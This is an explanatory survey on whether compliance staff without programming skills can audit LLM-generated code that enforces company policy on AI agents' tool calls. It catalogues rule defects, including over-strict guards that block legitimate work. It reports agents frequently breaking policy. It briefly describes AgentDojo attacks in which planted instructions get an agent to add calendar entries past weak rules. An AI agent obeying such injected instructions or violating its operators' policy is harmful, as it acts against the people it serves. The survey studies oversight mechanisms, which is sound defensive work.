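# Can non-programmers audit the generated code that enforces rules on AI agents?

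## What enforcement code is, who answers for it and what an audit must show

Enforcement code is software that sits between an AI agent and the tools it uses. An agent is a system built around a language model that acts by calling other software, such as a booking system or a payment service. Each request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "cancel reservation" with a reservation number. Before the tool runs, enforcement code checks the call against a written policy and allows or blocks it. Engineers used to write these checks by hand, but in newer systems a language model writes them from the policy document.

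The people who answer for the agent are often compliance officers or managers who know the policy and the business but do not program (domain experts). On present evidence, they can audit the code only in part. Hardly anyone has tested how much compliance officers catch when they review enforcement code, so the evidence comes from experiments on related material (spreadsheets, if-then rules, access rules and generated programs with explanations). Those experiments give little reason to rely on a non-programmer's reading of code, but somewhat better reason to rely on the same person's judgement of concrete cases when a programmer takes part.

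The case for having enforcement code is fairly strong. The usual alternative is to put the policy in the agent's instructions and trust the model to follow it. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a 167-line company policy. An agent built on GPT 5.4 got about 46% of the tasks right in all four attempts, and one built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 72%. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) ran a much smaller open model on the same tasks and found that 66.3% of the tool calls that change a record broke the policy.

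### From policy document to verdict

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that makes a good worked example. The IBM Research group released it as a software package called ToolGuard and tested it on the airline policy of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The policy's passage on cancellations contains several requirements, or clauses. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy and basic economy tickets need travel insurance. The agent must always get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling.

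First, a language model reads the policy document and descriptions of the agent's tools, and decides which clauses concern which tool. For example, it assigns the whole cancellation passage to the `cancel_reservation` tool. For each policy item, the model writes a name and description, copies the supporting sentences from the document, and writes example requests that comply with the item or violate it. In further passes, it looks for clauses it missed, splits compound clauses into small units (especially where "or" joins the conditions), and merges duplicates. It also sets aside any clause that code could not check with the information at hand, and notes the reason. A human expert may then correct the list on a screen that shows which policy sentences no item covers yet.

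A conventional program then generates a skeleton of data types and empty functions, which runs to more than 800 lines for the airline. A language model turns the examples into automatic tests and fills in one small function per policy item, revising until all the tests pass or a fixed number of attempts runs out. Each of these functions is a rule, the piece of enforcement code meant to implement a clause.

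Once the agent is in service, each time it proposes a tool call, the guard for that tool runs all its rules. The call goes ahead only if every rule passes. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan. Zwerdling and colleagues list three things a rule may use: the arguments of the tool call, the conversation so far, and other tools that only look up data, such as seat availability.

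The released software seems to offer less than that. Kang and colleagues, who ran the public code, report that its guards receive no conversation history. The usage examples on the package's PyPI download page, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, pass a guard only the tool's name, its arguments and a means of calling other tools. Kang and colleagues broke the airline policy into 43 separate requirements, and by their catalogue 19 of them depend on something said in the conversation, such as the customer's confirmation.

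In Python, the language ToolGuard writes, a rule for the cancellation passage might look like this (an illustration, simpler than real generated code):

```python
def guard_cancel_reservation(booking, now, customer_confirmed):
    recent = now - booking.created_at <= timedelta(hours=24)
    if not (recent or booking.cancelled_by_airline):
        if booking.cabin in ("basic_economy", "economy"):
            if not booking.has_insurance:
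                raise PolicyViolation("no travel insurance")
    if not customer_confirmed:
        raise PolicyViolation("customer has not confirmed")
```

A line that begins with `raise` blocks the tool call. If the program finishes without running such a line, the call is allowed. A patient reader with no training could probably follow the gist, though some rules are expressed only by what the code leaves out. For example, business-class customers may cancel at any time, and the code allows this by never mentioning them.

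Other systems use a notation closer to English. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give the example of an agent that can send money, and a policy that it must ask its user before paying anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Almost anyone can read these five lines, but they rely on a separate piece of software, not shown here, to determine who counts as a family member. If that software is wrong, the rule can give the wrong result. Similarly, `customer_confirmed` in the Python example looks simple but doesn't show how the confirmation is established. Some notations are much further from English. The rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) are in Datalog, a logic language from database research, and Kang and colleagues point out that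 the paper's airline rules handle conditions on the conversation by searching for keywords from a hand-tuned list. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematical proofs, and needs 583 lines for 45 rules over 43 tools.

The fully automatic version of the IBM pipeline, using models from early 2025, passed 75% of a hand-written test suite on average. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the guards raised the single-attempt success rate from 45% to 68.5%. Guards can also be too strict. When Kang and colleagues put ToolGuard in front of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, the share of tasks it got right in all four attempts fell from 72% to 58% because the guards stopped legitimate calls. A verdict that forbids what the policy permits is a false block, and one that permits what the policy forbids is a false allow.

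### Who answers for it

Four roles are involved with those lines of code, and in a small firm one person may fill several. The policy owner wrote the policy, or speaks for those who did, and knows its purpose. The engineer runs the generator, connects the guards to the agent and can read the generated code. The accountable manager puts the agent into service and answers for what it does, under whatever legal duties apply. The auditor, internal or external, has to establish whether the code enforces the policy. Only the engineer's job normally requires programming.

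In most published systems, engineers or the researchers themselves do the checking. Langflow is a commonly used agent-building platform, and its documentation for a ToolGuard component, *Policies (Beta)*, describes developers entering the policies and generating the guards. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote their own reference answers and test suite, and Kang and colleagues audited their own model's output. In *LEANGUARD*, a model drafts the rules and people who can read Lean correct them by hand.

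In the IBM design, the domain expert can review the list of policy items before any code exists. The expert sees English descriptions, quoted sentences and example requests. The paper marks this review as optional, but the developers are firmer on PyPI, where they say they keep the two halves of the software separate because a language model's output is not deterministic and the results "need to be reviewed by a human". In both accounts the expert approves a specification, and only tests written by a model check whether the code follows it.

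### "Interpretable because it is code"

Zwerdling and colleagues call their mechanism "deterministic and interpretable". Wang and colleagues describe rule-based safeguards as "auditable and predictable" and aim to give users a human-interpretable language. Much of what they claim is true.

Enforcement code returns the same verdict whenever it is given the same facts, regardless of a customer's tone or clever wording. The whole mechanism can be inspected, because it consists of the code's text and the helper functions and data it calls on. When a customer disputes a refusal, an engineer can run the case again, find the line that produced the verdict and trace it to a policy clause, since the pipeline stores the supporting sentences with each policy item. If the line is wrong, the engineer can change it and rerun old cases to see which other verdicts change. A neural network can't be traced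 and corrected this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular clause.

A guardrail can also be written as a prompt instead of code. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) turns design documents into a list of English rules with examples, which a language model uses to judge an application's inputs and outputs. In the paper's human-resources application, GPT-4o classified 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs correctly. A compliance officer could read the whole prompt and still not know how the model will judge the next request. Code does determine the verdict, but the officer may be unable to read it.

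The guards run deterministically, but the model may write them differently if it generates them again, so an approval covers only one version. Langflow's component has a setting that regenerates the guards, another that reuses stored ones, and a switch that skips policy checks. An auditor would need to know about all three. Determinism also makes errors systematic. Yu and colleagues write that an enforcement layer without judgement will execute a defective rule "exactly as written", and it will do so every time the case comes up.

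The larger difficulty is that "interpretable" doesn't specify who must be able to interpret the code. All source code is readable by someone, but establishing whether the accountable manager can check it requires evidence from people. Wang and colleagues measure how many unsafe actions their rules stop and how many milliseconds the checks take. Zwerdling and colleagues measure test passes and completed tasks. These are sensible measures, but they don't show whether a manager who reads a rule will notice that it is wrong.

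### Four things an auditor may have to do

"Auditing the code" covers several jobs, some much harder than others. The order below is based on reasoning about what each job demands of the reader, not on measurement.

The easiest task is finding the rule for a given clause. If each rule includes the policy sentence it came from, this is close to looking something up in an index and requires no programming. It gets harder when a clause applies in many places. The airline requires explicit confirmation for every action that changes a booking, so an auditor should expect to find that requirement in the guard for each of those actions.

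Predicting the verdict on a given case is harder. Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket three days ago, has travel insurance, wants to cancel because her plans changed, and has confirmed. A reader of the Python example has to see that the 24-hour condition fails, that the airline did not cancel, that `not (recent or ...)` is therefore true, that the cabin is economy, and that the insurance nevertheless prevents the block. The verdict is allow. To reach it, the reader has to follow the order of the lines and the scope of a "not", but can at least use the facts of the case to find the relevant conditions.

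To notice that a rule is wrong, the reader has to find, without help, a case where it gives the wrong verdict. The Python example is wrong. The full airline policy, as Kang and colleagues catalogue it, requires that the insurance cover the customer's reason for cancelling, but the code checks only whether she has insurance. If her insurance does not cover a change of plans, the verdict is a false allow. A reader could predict every verdict correctly and still miss this error, because it shows only when someone compares the code with the policy. Some errors are easier to notice. Kang and colleagues found that a model had copied a free-baggage allowance of four bags as three, which a domain expert who knows the allowance could catch without knowing how to program.

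The hardest errors to notice are omissions. An omission is a clause, condition or exception of the policy that no rule implements, so there is no faulty line for a reader to spot. In the case study in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in one pass, and they gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written cases. They failed the remaining case because no rule prevented customers from paying for a flight change with a travel certificate. On the benchmark's recorded conversations, the incomplete set behaved exactly like a complete, hand-audited one, presumably because no customer in the recordings had tried to pay that way. The gap was found because somebody had already gone through the policy by hand and written a case for that clause.

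To find omissions, an auditor therefore has to start from the policy and work towards the code. Kang and colleagues did the same task with a model-written checklist, which is a list of requirements for a second model to apply rather than code. They compared each of the policy's 43 requirements with the checklist and found 34 stated exactly, eight stated partly and one missing. The missing one was the ban on changing cabin once the customer has flown any part of the trip. Zwerdling and colleagues likewise argue that a domain expert will find it easier to remove wrongly included passages than to spot passages the model overlooked. They did not test this on any experts, and their best-balanced model overlooked roughly a quarter of the relevant passages.

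Some clauses are deliberately left without a rule. *LEANGUARD* covers only the part of each policy that tool calls can enforce. The IBM pipeline sets aside clauses it cannot check, and its guards can stop a forbidden cancellation but cannot make an agent carry out a required one. An auditor needs a list of the deliberate exclusions to tell them from accidental omissions.

### Validation and verification

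Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the code meets a stated specification, from validation, which checks whether the rule captures what the policy's owners intend. The two are easy to confuse in an audit. Computers can do much of the verification, sometimes with mathematical certainty, but validation needs somebody who knows what the policy is for.

*VeriGuard* (2025) validates, tests and formally verifies its policy code in separate steps. However, a language model writes both the policy function and the formal constraints that a verifier checks it against, using the same request and description of the agent. If the model misreads a clause the same way both times, the proof succeeds even though the rule is wrong. ToolGuard's tests have the same weakness because they come from examples that a model derived from its own reading of the policy. Yu and colleagues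 observe that the resulting assurance is limited to what those tests cover. An expert who corrects the examples beforehand supplies some of the missing validation, which is the best argument for making that review compulsory.

Sometimes the policy itself is wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) documents three places where the text of the airline policy departs from the intended behaviour. One clause offers $50 per passenger to customers who complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel their booking. The intention was also to compensate customers who decided to fly anyway after the same delay, but the clause, read literally, gives them nothing. Kang and colleagues catalogue the policy faithfully, so they list the change or cancellation as part of the requirement. A rule built from that entry would match the clause word for word and pass any verification against it. Someone who handles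 complaints at the airline would probably object on seeing the rule turn a customer away.

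## What goes wrong when a policy is turned into code

A language model can turn a policy into faulty code even when the policy's wording matches its owners' intentions. Knowing roughly which faults are common helps an auditor search for them, and Yu and colleagues have published the most detailed count available. Their system, NOMOS, compiles a written policy into rules that check an agent's tool calls. They recorded every rule the model proposed, including those NOMOS repaired or threw out.

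### A count of faulty rules

NOMOS splits the policy into clauses and has a model propose rules for them. It does this five times, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Each proposed rule names the tools it guards and a condition, which the model picks from a list that a person prepared. Some rules block a tool while the condition holds, and others block it until the condition holds. For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the tool `update_reservation_flights` while `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true.

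The model was gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model that a company can run on its own hardware. It proposed 79 rules for the airline policy and 53 for τ²-bench's retail policy, which covers an online shop. Of these, 29 airline rules (36.7%) and 7 retail rules (13.2%) had what Yu and colleagues call structural defects, meaning they named real tools but could not work properly.

| Defect | Airline (of 79) | Retail (of 53) |
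|---|---|---|
| Guards all tools, though the clause concerns only some | 11 | 2 |
| Looks up an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for a condition that nothing can fulfil | 5 | 0 |
| Requires the customer's confirmation for mere look-ups | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool that would fulfil its own condition | 0 | 4 |

A rule that guards all tools can guard some that it has nothing to do with. When Yu and colleagues switched off the check for this defect, a rule about who is entitled to compensation guarded the tool that books flights.

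The missing arguments mostly came from the clause on travel insurance. The model attached it to the tool that changes flights, but the condition can't be checked from that tool's arguments, so the rule would have blocked every change. The impossible conditions have a similar effect. One rule blocked tools until the agent had authenticated the customer, but the airline's agent has no tool for doing that. The confirmation defect is milder. The agent would have needed the customer's explicit "yes" before checking whether a flight was on time.

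The percentages are shares of proposals over five runs, so one misreading can count several times. In a separate experiment, which comes closer to what an auditor would face, Yu and colleagues took a fresh set of proposals and turned off all their checks. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

A stronger model reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. Yu and colleagues also had a frontier model compile the airline policy. Six of its 91 candidates looked up an argument that the tool did not have. One of its finished rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, which would have stopped the agent from doing anything. In the small model's two compilations, NOMOS rejected no candidates for naming a nonexistent tool, the kind of fault people usually expect from language models.

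### A rule that locks the agent out

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, by finding the customer's account from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule for all tools. NOMOS stores its rules as short data entries, but in Python the rule would look roughly like this:

```python
def guard_any_tool(tool, customer):
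    if not customer.authenticated:
        raise PolicyViolation("authenticate the user first")
```

Suppose a customer wants to return a pair of shoes and gives her email address. The agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`. The guard runs before the tool, finds that `customer.authenticated` is false, and blocks the call. The agent then tries `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, and the guard blocks that call for the same reason. Only those two tools can set `customer.authenticated` to true, so the agent can never authenticate any customer.

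NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting the two tools:

```python
def guard_any_tool(tool, customer):
    if tool in ("find_user_id_by_email", "find_user_id_by_name_zip"):
        return   # these tools do the authenticating
    if not customer.authenticated:
        raise PolicyViolation("authenticate the user first")
```

Here `return` ends the check without blocking anything, and the text after `#` is a comment, a note for readers that the computer skips.

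The faulty version is arguably closer to the policy's wording than the repaired one. A compliance officer who compared both with the clause might well prefer the faulty one, because only someone who knows which tools perform authentication would see the problem. Anyone running the agent would soon notice it. A program can also find the fault beforehand by listing the tools that can satisfy a rule's condition and checking whether the rule applies to those tools too.

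But that check covers only one rule at a time. Two rules that are each harmless alone can block each other's tools, and Yu and colleagues report that NOMOS loads such a pair without flagging the conflict.

### A rule that is the wrong way round

The other example comes from a telephone company's policy that Yu and colleagues used while developing NOMOS, so it is not part of the count above. The clause reads "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a ban on sending a payment request while an overdue bill is outstanding:

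```python
def guard_send_payment_request(customer):
    if customer.has_overdue_bill:
        raise PolicyViolation("an overdue bill is outstanding")
```

The correct rule differs by one word (and its message):

```python
def guard_send_payment_request(customer):
    if not customer.has_overdue_bill:
        raise PolicyViolation("no bill is overdue")
```

The faulty rule's result is always the opposite of what the company wants. It blocks payment requests to customers who owe money for last month, and if it were the only rule, it would let the agent send requests to customers who owe nothing.

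None of NOMOS's structural checks detects this, because the tool exists, it has the right arguments, and the condition can be true or false. Yu and colleagues found the fault by replay, which runs the rule over recorded conversations. The rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly. The same condition was right for `resume_line`, a tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it makes sense to block a customer with unpaid bills. There it blocked none of the 44 legitimate calls to the tool.

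Checking the code for the clause's words won't reveal this fault, because "overdue" and "payment request" appear in both. But finding it requires no knowledge of how the company's software fits together. Someone from the billing department who can follow an `if` and a `raise` can see that the verdict is wrong by considering one customer with an overdue bill.

Reversed rules also appeared in an early version of NOMOS, in which the model wrote rules more freely. Yu and colleagues then restricted the model to statements of the form "block when …" and had a conventional program determine the type of rule from the condition. They report that the reversals disappeared.

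### Rules that cover too much or too little

Some rules pass every structural check and aren't reversed, but still cover the wrong cases. For example, the airline forbids customers with basic economy tickets from changing their flights but lets them change to a better cabin. One tool, `update_reservation_flights`, makes both kinds of change, so the basic economy rule blocks both. In a sample of refusals that Yu and colleagues examined, 15 came from this rule, all involving customers who wanted to change only the cabin. At least four of the 15 were clearly false blocks.

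The researchers' hand-written reference rules, which they used to measure violations, contained the same mistake, so comparing the generated rules with the reference could not reveal it. An auditor who is offered a second, independently written set of rules as proof can't rule out a shared mistake, because two authors who read the same clause and see the same tool name can easily make the same error.

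A rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it implements. Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that lets a travel assistant create a calendar event only if the account holder asked for that title and those participants. Despite its name, the condition `action_requested_by_user` in the compiled rule checks only whether the user has asked for a change of any kind. In one test, the user had asked the assistant to send an email, and an attacker had planted an instruction to add a hotel booking to the calendar. The rule allowed the calendar entry.

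The failures that are hardest to notice are rules that never take effect. A condition called `recipient_unknown` looked up an argument named `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was named `recipients`. The condition was therefore never true, and the rule against writing to unknown addresses didn't block any emails. When an argument is missing, a rule that blocks until something is true will block forever, and somebody will complain. But a rule that blocks while something is true will never block, so customers will have no blocked action to complain about.

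Yu and colleagues measured the harm using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the messages and documents that an agent reads. In its workplace-chat tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded because of inactive rules of this kind. Substituting a broader condition stopped all of these attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

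### Conditions that disappear

Policies are full of short qualifying phrases such as "their own", "pending" or "during office hours", and a translation can lose them without looking any the worse. In Rego, a widely used language for access rules, permission for patients to view their own records could look like this (an illustration):

```
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "patient"
    input.action == "view"
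    input.resource.type == "medical_record"
    input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

The request goes through only if all four lines between the braces are true. The last line expresses the word "own". Without it, the code still runs, but any patient can view any other patient's record.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, counted how often this happens when someone simply asks Anthropic's model Claude to translate a sentence into Rego. In the 77 translations they examined closely, Claude left out the ownership condition for three of the five sentences that involved ownership, and the status condition for four of the nine that involved a status such as "pending". Five of the eight prohibitions also came out without a working ban. The code for these often began with a line that refuses everything by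 default, which looks like a ban, but any other rule that allows the request overrides it.

The numbers are small, and the researchers do not name the version of Claude. Their own system, which breaks each sentence into parts before writing code, kept all the ownership and status conditions. It searches the original sentence for phrases like "their own" and sends the code back if the matching condition is missing. This is sensible, but the evaluation counted the same conditions the safeguard checks for, so the perfect scores are not surprising. The safeguard does not cover other qualifiers, such as office hours. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Gupta describes time limits and approvals dropping out of generated rules, so temporary access becomes permanent.

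Dropped conditions also explain many of the errors that Wang and colleagues found when a model wrote rules in AgentSpec, the notation of the family-payment example above. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, which is an event such as an action the agent is about to take. It has a check, which lists conditions that must all hold, and an enforcement, which is what happens if they do: the software may stop the action, ask the user, have the model reconsider or carry out some other action. One hand-written rule prevents a household robot from pouring water over a laptop:

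```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The condition relies on a list of things that may safely get wet, such as houseplants. When OpenAI's o1 was asked for a rule against dangerous pouring, it banned all pouring, which has the same effect as deleting the `check` line, so the robot could no longer water the plants. Deleting a condition in AgentSpec blocks more actions because the rule forbids them, whereas deleting one in the Rego example let more people in because that rule grants permission. A reviewer has to know which type of rule it is to judge whether a missing condition is dangerous or merely annoying.

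Other rules written by o1 were too narrow. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. A rule about misplaced candles didn't check whether the candle was lit, and a rule to protect system files recognised only the files named in its examples. For the robot tasks, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall means the share of dangerous actions that were blocked. By those definitions, the rules would have missed about three in ten dangerous actions. However, the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would make it recall, so the two figures are only a rough guide.

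Systems more recent than OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, do better on single sentences. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports on the translation of 714 access-control sentences with open-weight models. In blind marking, 95.7% of the translations were faithful to the source and 31 had errors. In an automatic check, the software restated each rule in English and a model compared the restatement with the original sentence. Together with a few simple tests, this check flagged 26 of the 31 errors.

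Checks of a rule's form alone are much weaker. The same group deliberately widened correct rules for an earlier system, for instance by giving access to a patient's whole record instead of only the medical identifier. Five structural tests caught 9.2% of these errors.

Their newer system can also mislead human reviewers. The Policy Machine, the software from the US standards institute NIST that enforces the finished rules, cannot check a condition such as "after registration closes". The ordinary export therefore writes the condition into the file as a comment, which a reviewer would see but the software would ignore. Habib and colleagues also tested a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions, so that the software refuses those requests.

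### How to read a generator's scores

An auditor may be shown a pass rate instead of the rules themselves, and a pass rate can hide errors in those rules. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), which describes an earlier system, reports that 371 of 389 access-control policies compiled (95.3%), meaning that the computer accepted them as valid Rego code. Of those 371 policies, 82.2% passed their positive tests, which check requests the policy should allow, and 98.9% passed their negative tests, which check requests it should refuse.

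The negative score can make the code look better than it is, because these rules refuse anything they do not expressly allow. A broken rule that never allows anything would pass every negative test. The positive score depends heavily on the tests. When a simpler program wrote them instead of a language model, the pass rate fell to 62.1%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the failures on the tests, not the code. If they are right, an auditor can learn little about the code from the score.

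The tests also have the same weakness as ToolGuard's, because the tests and the code come from the same model-generated breakdown of each sentence. If the breakdown omits "their own", no test will check for it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the tests from the code.

Overall scores can also combine missing rules with wrong ones, which are different problems for an auditor. In their later comparison, direct prompting produced fully correct code for 15.3% of 372 sentences and their system for 50.3%. Code counted as correct if it compiled, met a style checker's standards and passed both kinds of test. Most of the gap came from sentences for which Claude produced no code. On the 77 sentences where both methods produced something, direct prompting scored 74.0% and their system 90.9%.

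Current models also produce rules quickly and cheaply. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes, at about three cents per policy. An engineer would cost roughly $11 per rule. The rules had to compile, which tests their grammar but not their meaning. People reviewed a random sample of 100 policies, and two model-based agents cross-checked all of them. At this speed, a company can easily generate more rules than its staff will read.

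### Clauses that never become rules

Counts of faulty rules leave out the clauses for which the model proposed no rule. NOMOS's model proposed rules for only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve retail sections. Some of the remaining text may contain nothing enforceable, but some of the gaps let violations through. In the retail tests, 40 forbidden changes got past the finished rules, and 21 of them fell under two clauses that no rule covered. One limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the identical item. Most of another 14 got through because the rule for the confirmation requirement did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address.

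Yu and colleagues nearly missed the first two gaps because the hand-written rules they used to measure violations did not properly cover those clauses either. Under those rules, only 3.3% of the agent's changes counted as violations. After an audit of a sample of calls exposed the problem, they added the two clauses to the hand-written rules, and the figure rose to 6.9% even though the generated rules had not changed. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out, putting a policy in executable form does not prove that it is complete.

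Longer and more legalistic documents may be harder still. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic pipeline on four public documents in which people had marked the passages that contain obligations. The pipeline covered 76% of the marked passages in the US health-privacy rule HIPAA but only 55% in the EU AI Act, which had just 20. In a separate test of the pipeline's parts, GPT-5-mini covered 93%, so the results depend heavily on the model and set-up. Even there, its rules matched the human versions less closely on conditions than on actors, requirements or exceptions. The documents were all laws and standards, and a company's own policy for a customer-service agent may be easier to divide into rules.

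### The same mistakes by hand

Programmers made these mistakes long before language models did. In 2004, Colorado launched a computer system to decide who was entitled to Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and welfare payments. State programmers translated the eligibility rules into tables that the system applied. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) reviewed the state's notes on its corrections and found that programmers had entered over nine hundred incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. She does not give the total number of rules, so the error rate is unknown.

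Her examples match the faults above quite well. The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. It turned pregnant women away for not being "in an approved facility". It cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, which Colorado law did not allow. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, when the national rate was 5.5%. Not all of these errors came from wrong rules.

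Citron attributes such errors partly to programmers' lack of "policy knowledge". Programmers also like simple yes-or-no questions, and policies often aren't simple. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month rule.

Colorado's caseworkers knew the policy, reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions, yet hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions still went out. Even years later, people who lost benefits could not readily tell whether a wrong rule or a wrong fact was to blame. This suggests that having experts review a system's recommendations is not enough to prevent wrong decisions. But the caseworkers saw one case at a time and were not auditing the rules, so the case doesn't show what a deliberate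 audit would have found.

### What a reviewer must know to spot each defect

The table below groups the defects by whether a reviewer most needs to know the policy, the agent's tools, or what the code does. The grouping is a judgement based on the examples, and nobody has tested it on reviewers. Most defects require some knowledge of all three, since even a policy expert has to find out what the code does.

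All five defects in the NOMOS count belong under tools. Knowing the policy helps a compliance officer little with these, but software can find most of them by comparing lists of names. The company most needs its domain experts for the defects listed under the policy, because software that has only the code and the tool descriptions cannot detect what is missing.

| Knowledge needed | Defect | Example | Likely wrong verdict |
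|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | A clause has no rule | Nothing limits where a refund may go | False allow |
| The policy | A qualifier or exception is missing | "Their own records" becomes anyone's records | False allow if the rule permits, false block if it forbids |
| The policy | The rule adds a requirement | An income limit for cancer patients that no law contains | False block |
| The tools | The rule blocks the tool that would fulfil it | No authentication until the customer is authenticated | False block |
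| The tools | Nothing can fulfil the condition | Authentication at an airline whose agent has no tool for it | False block |
| The tools | The tool lacks the argument | The rule looks up `recipient`, the tool has `recipients` | False allow if the rule blocks "while", false block if it blocks "until" |
| The tools | The rule guards too many tools | Confirmation before checking a flight's status | False block |
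| The tools | One tool does two jobs | A ban on flight changes also stops cabin changes | False block |
| The code | The condition is reversed | No payment request while a bill is overdue | Both |
| The code | The condition checks less than its name suggests | Any request by the user counts as a request for this calendar event | False allow |
| The code | A default refusal stands in for a ban | Another rule allows what the policy forbids | False allow |
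| The code | The condition is only a comment | The machine grants a permission without checking its time limit | False allow |

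## Line-by-line inspection: the evidence from spreadsheets

The most obvious way to look for these defects is inspection, which means reading the code for errors without running it. For more than thirty years, researchers have given accountants and business students spreadsheets containing errors and counted how many they found.

A spreadsheet is a kind of program. Each formula is an instruction that the computer carries out, and a formula can make decisions as well as add up numbers. Part of the airline's cancellation rule would fit into one cell (an illustration):

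```
=IF(AND(B2="economy", C2="none"), "block", "allow")
```

If B2 holds the cabin and C2 the type of insurance, this formula blocks economy customers who have no insurance. Business people write and check formulas as part of their ordinary work, which they rarely do with Python, so spreadsheets are the best-studied case of non-programmers checking executable logic. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) reports the pooled result of eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants. Researchers planted errors, and the average catch rate, which is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, was 63%.

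### Why a spreadsheet should be easier to check

A spreadsheet shows the result of every formula next to its label. If the wage bill for a firm of six people is four million dollars, somebody may notice the error without reading any formula. Enforcement code produces no result to check until a tool call arrives. Its errors also show up in fewer cases. A wrong formula often distorts the final figure every time anyone opens the file, whereas the airline rule that ignores what the insurance covers gives a wrong verdict only when a customer's policy doesn't cover her reason for cancelling.

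People who check spreadsheets usually know the notation, and often they wrote the formulas themselves. Purser and Chadwick (2008) report in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users* that over 85% of the users surveyed had also developed the spreadsheet they used. A compliance officer reviewing generated rules doesn't know the notation and didn't write the rules. Most of the inspection experiments, however, gave people a spreadsheet that somebody else had made, which is closer to an audit.

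A compliance officer auditing enforcement code has one advantage over a spreadsheet reader, which is a written policy to check the code against, clause by clause. Many spreadsheets have no written specification, so a reader has to guess what the author meant to include.

### What readers found

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The participants found only about 55% of the errors, even though the researchers considered them simple and conspicuous.

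*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people miss errors because of how a spreadsheet is laid out. In the experiment, 113 MBA students looked for eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups worked on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas, and a fifth had a printout with each formula in small type under its result. The students found about half the errors. Those with paper found more than those with only a screen, but took longer. The printout with formulas under the results didn't help people find errors, though it seemed to reduce the number of correct cells they reported as errors.

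Students who could consult the formulas found no more errors than students who saw only the numbers. Perhaps those with the formulas made little use of them and mostly judged whether the numbers looked right. If so, part of the catch rate in these experiments depends on visible values, which enforcement code does not have.

In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 undergraduates studying information systems inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. To get the best out of the students, Panko made them spend the full 45 minutes on the individual part. Students working alone caught 63% of the errors, and the groups reported 83%.

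These results all come from laboratory experiments. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, point out that the spreadsheets were small and that most experiments gave people no training in finding errors. Spreadsheets used in business are larger and more complicated, which should make errors harder to find, but the people who check them may know the business better and have more reason to care.

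### What knowledge of the subject adds

The 1993 experiment is the most useful for this question because it separated accounting expertise from spreadsheet expertise. Some errors concerned accounting, such as a misunderstanding of depreciation, and others concerned the spreadsheet itself, such as a formula that refers to the wrong cell. The accountants were better at finding the accounting errors. People with a lot of spreadsheet experience were no better at finding the formula errors, although they worked faster. Participants with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the least time.

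This is mildly encouraging for a compliance officer, because knowing the subject helped people find errors of substance in a notation they could read. But *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) reports that the gain was small, and it appeared in the accountants' own field. It gives no reason to expect that a policy expert would notice a rule that looks up `recipient` when the tool has `recipients`.

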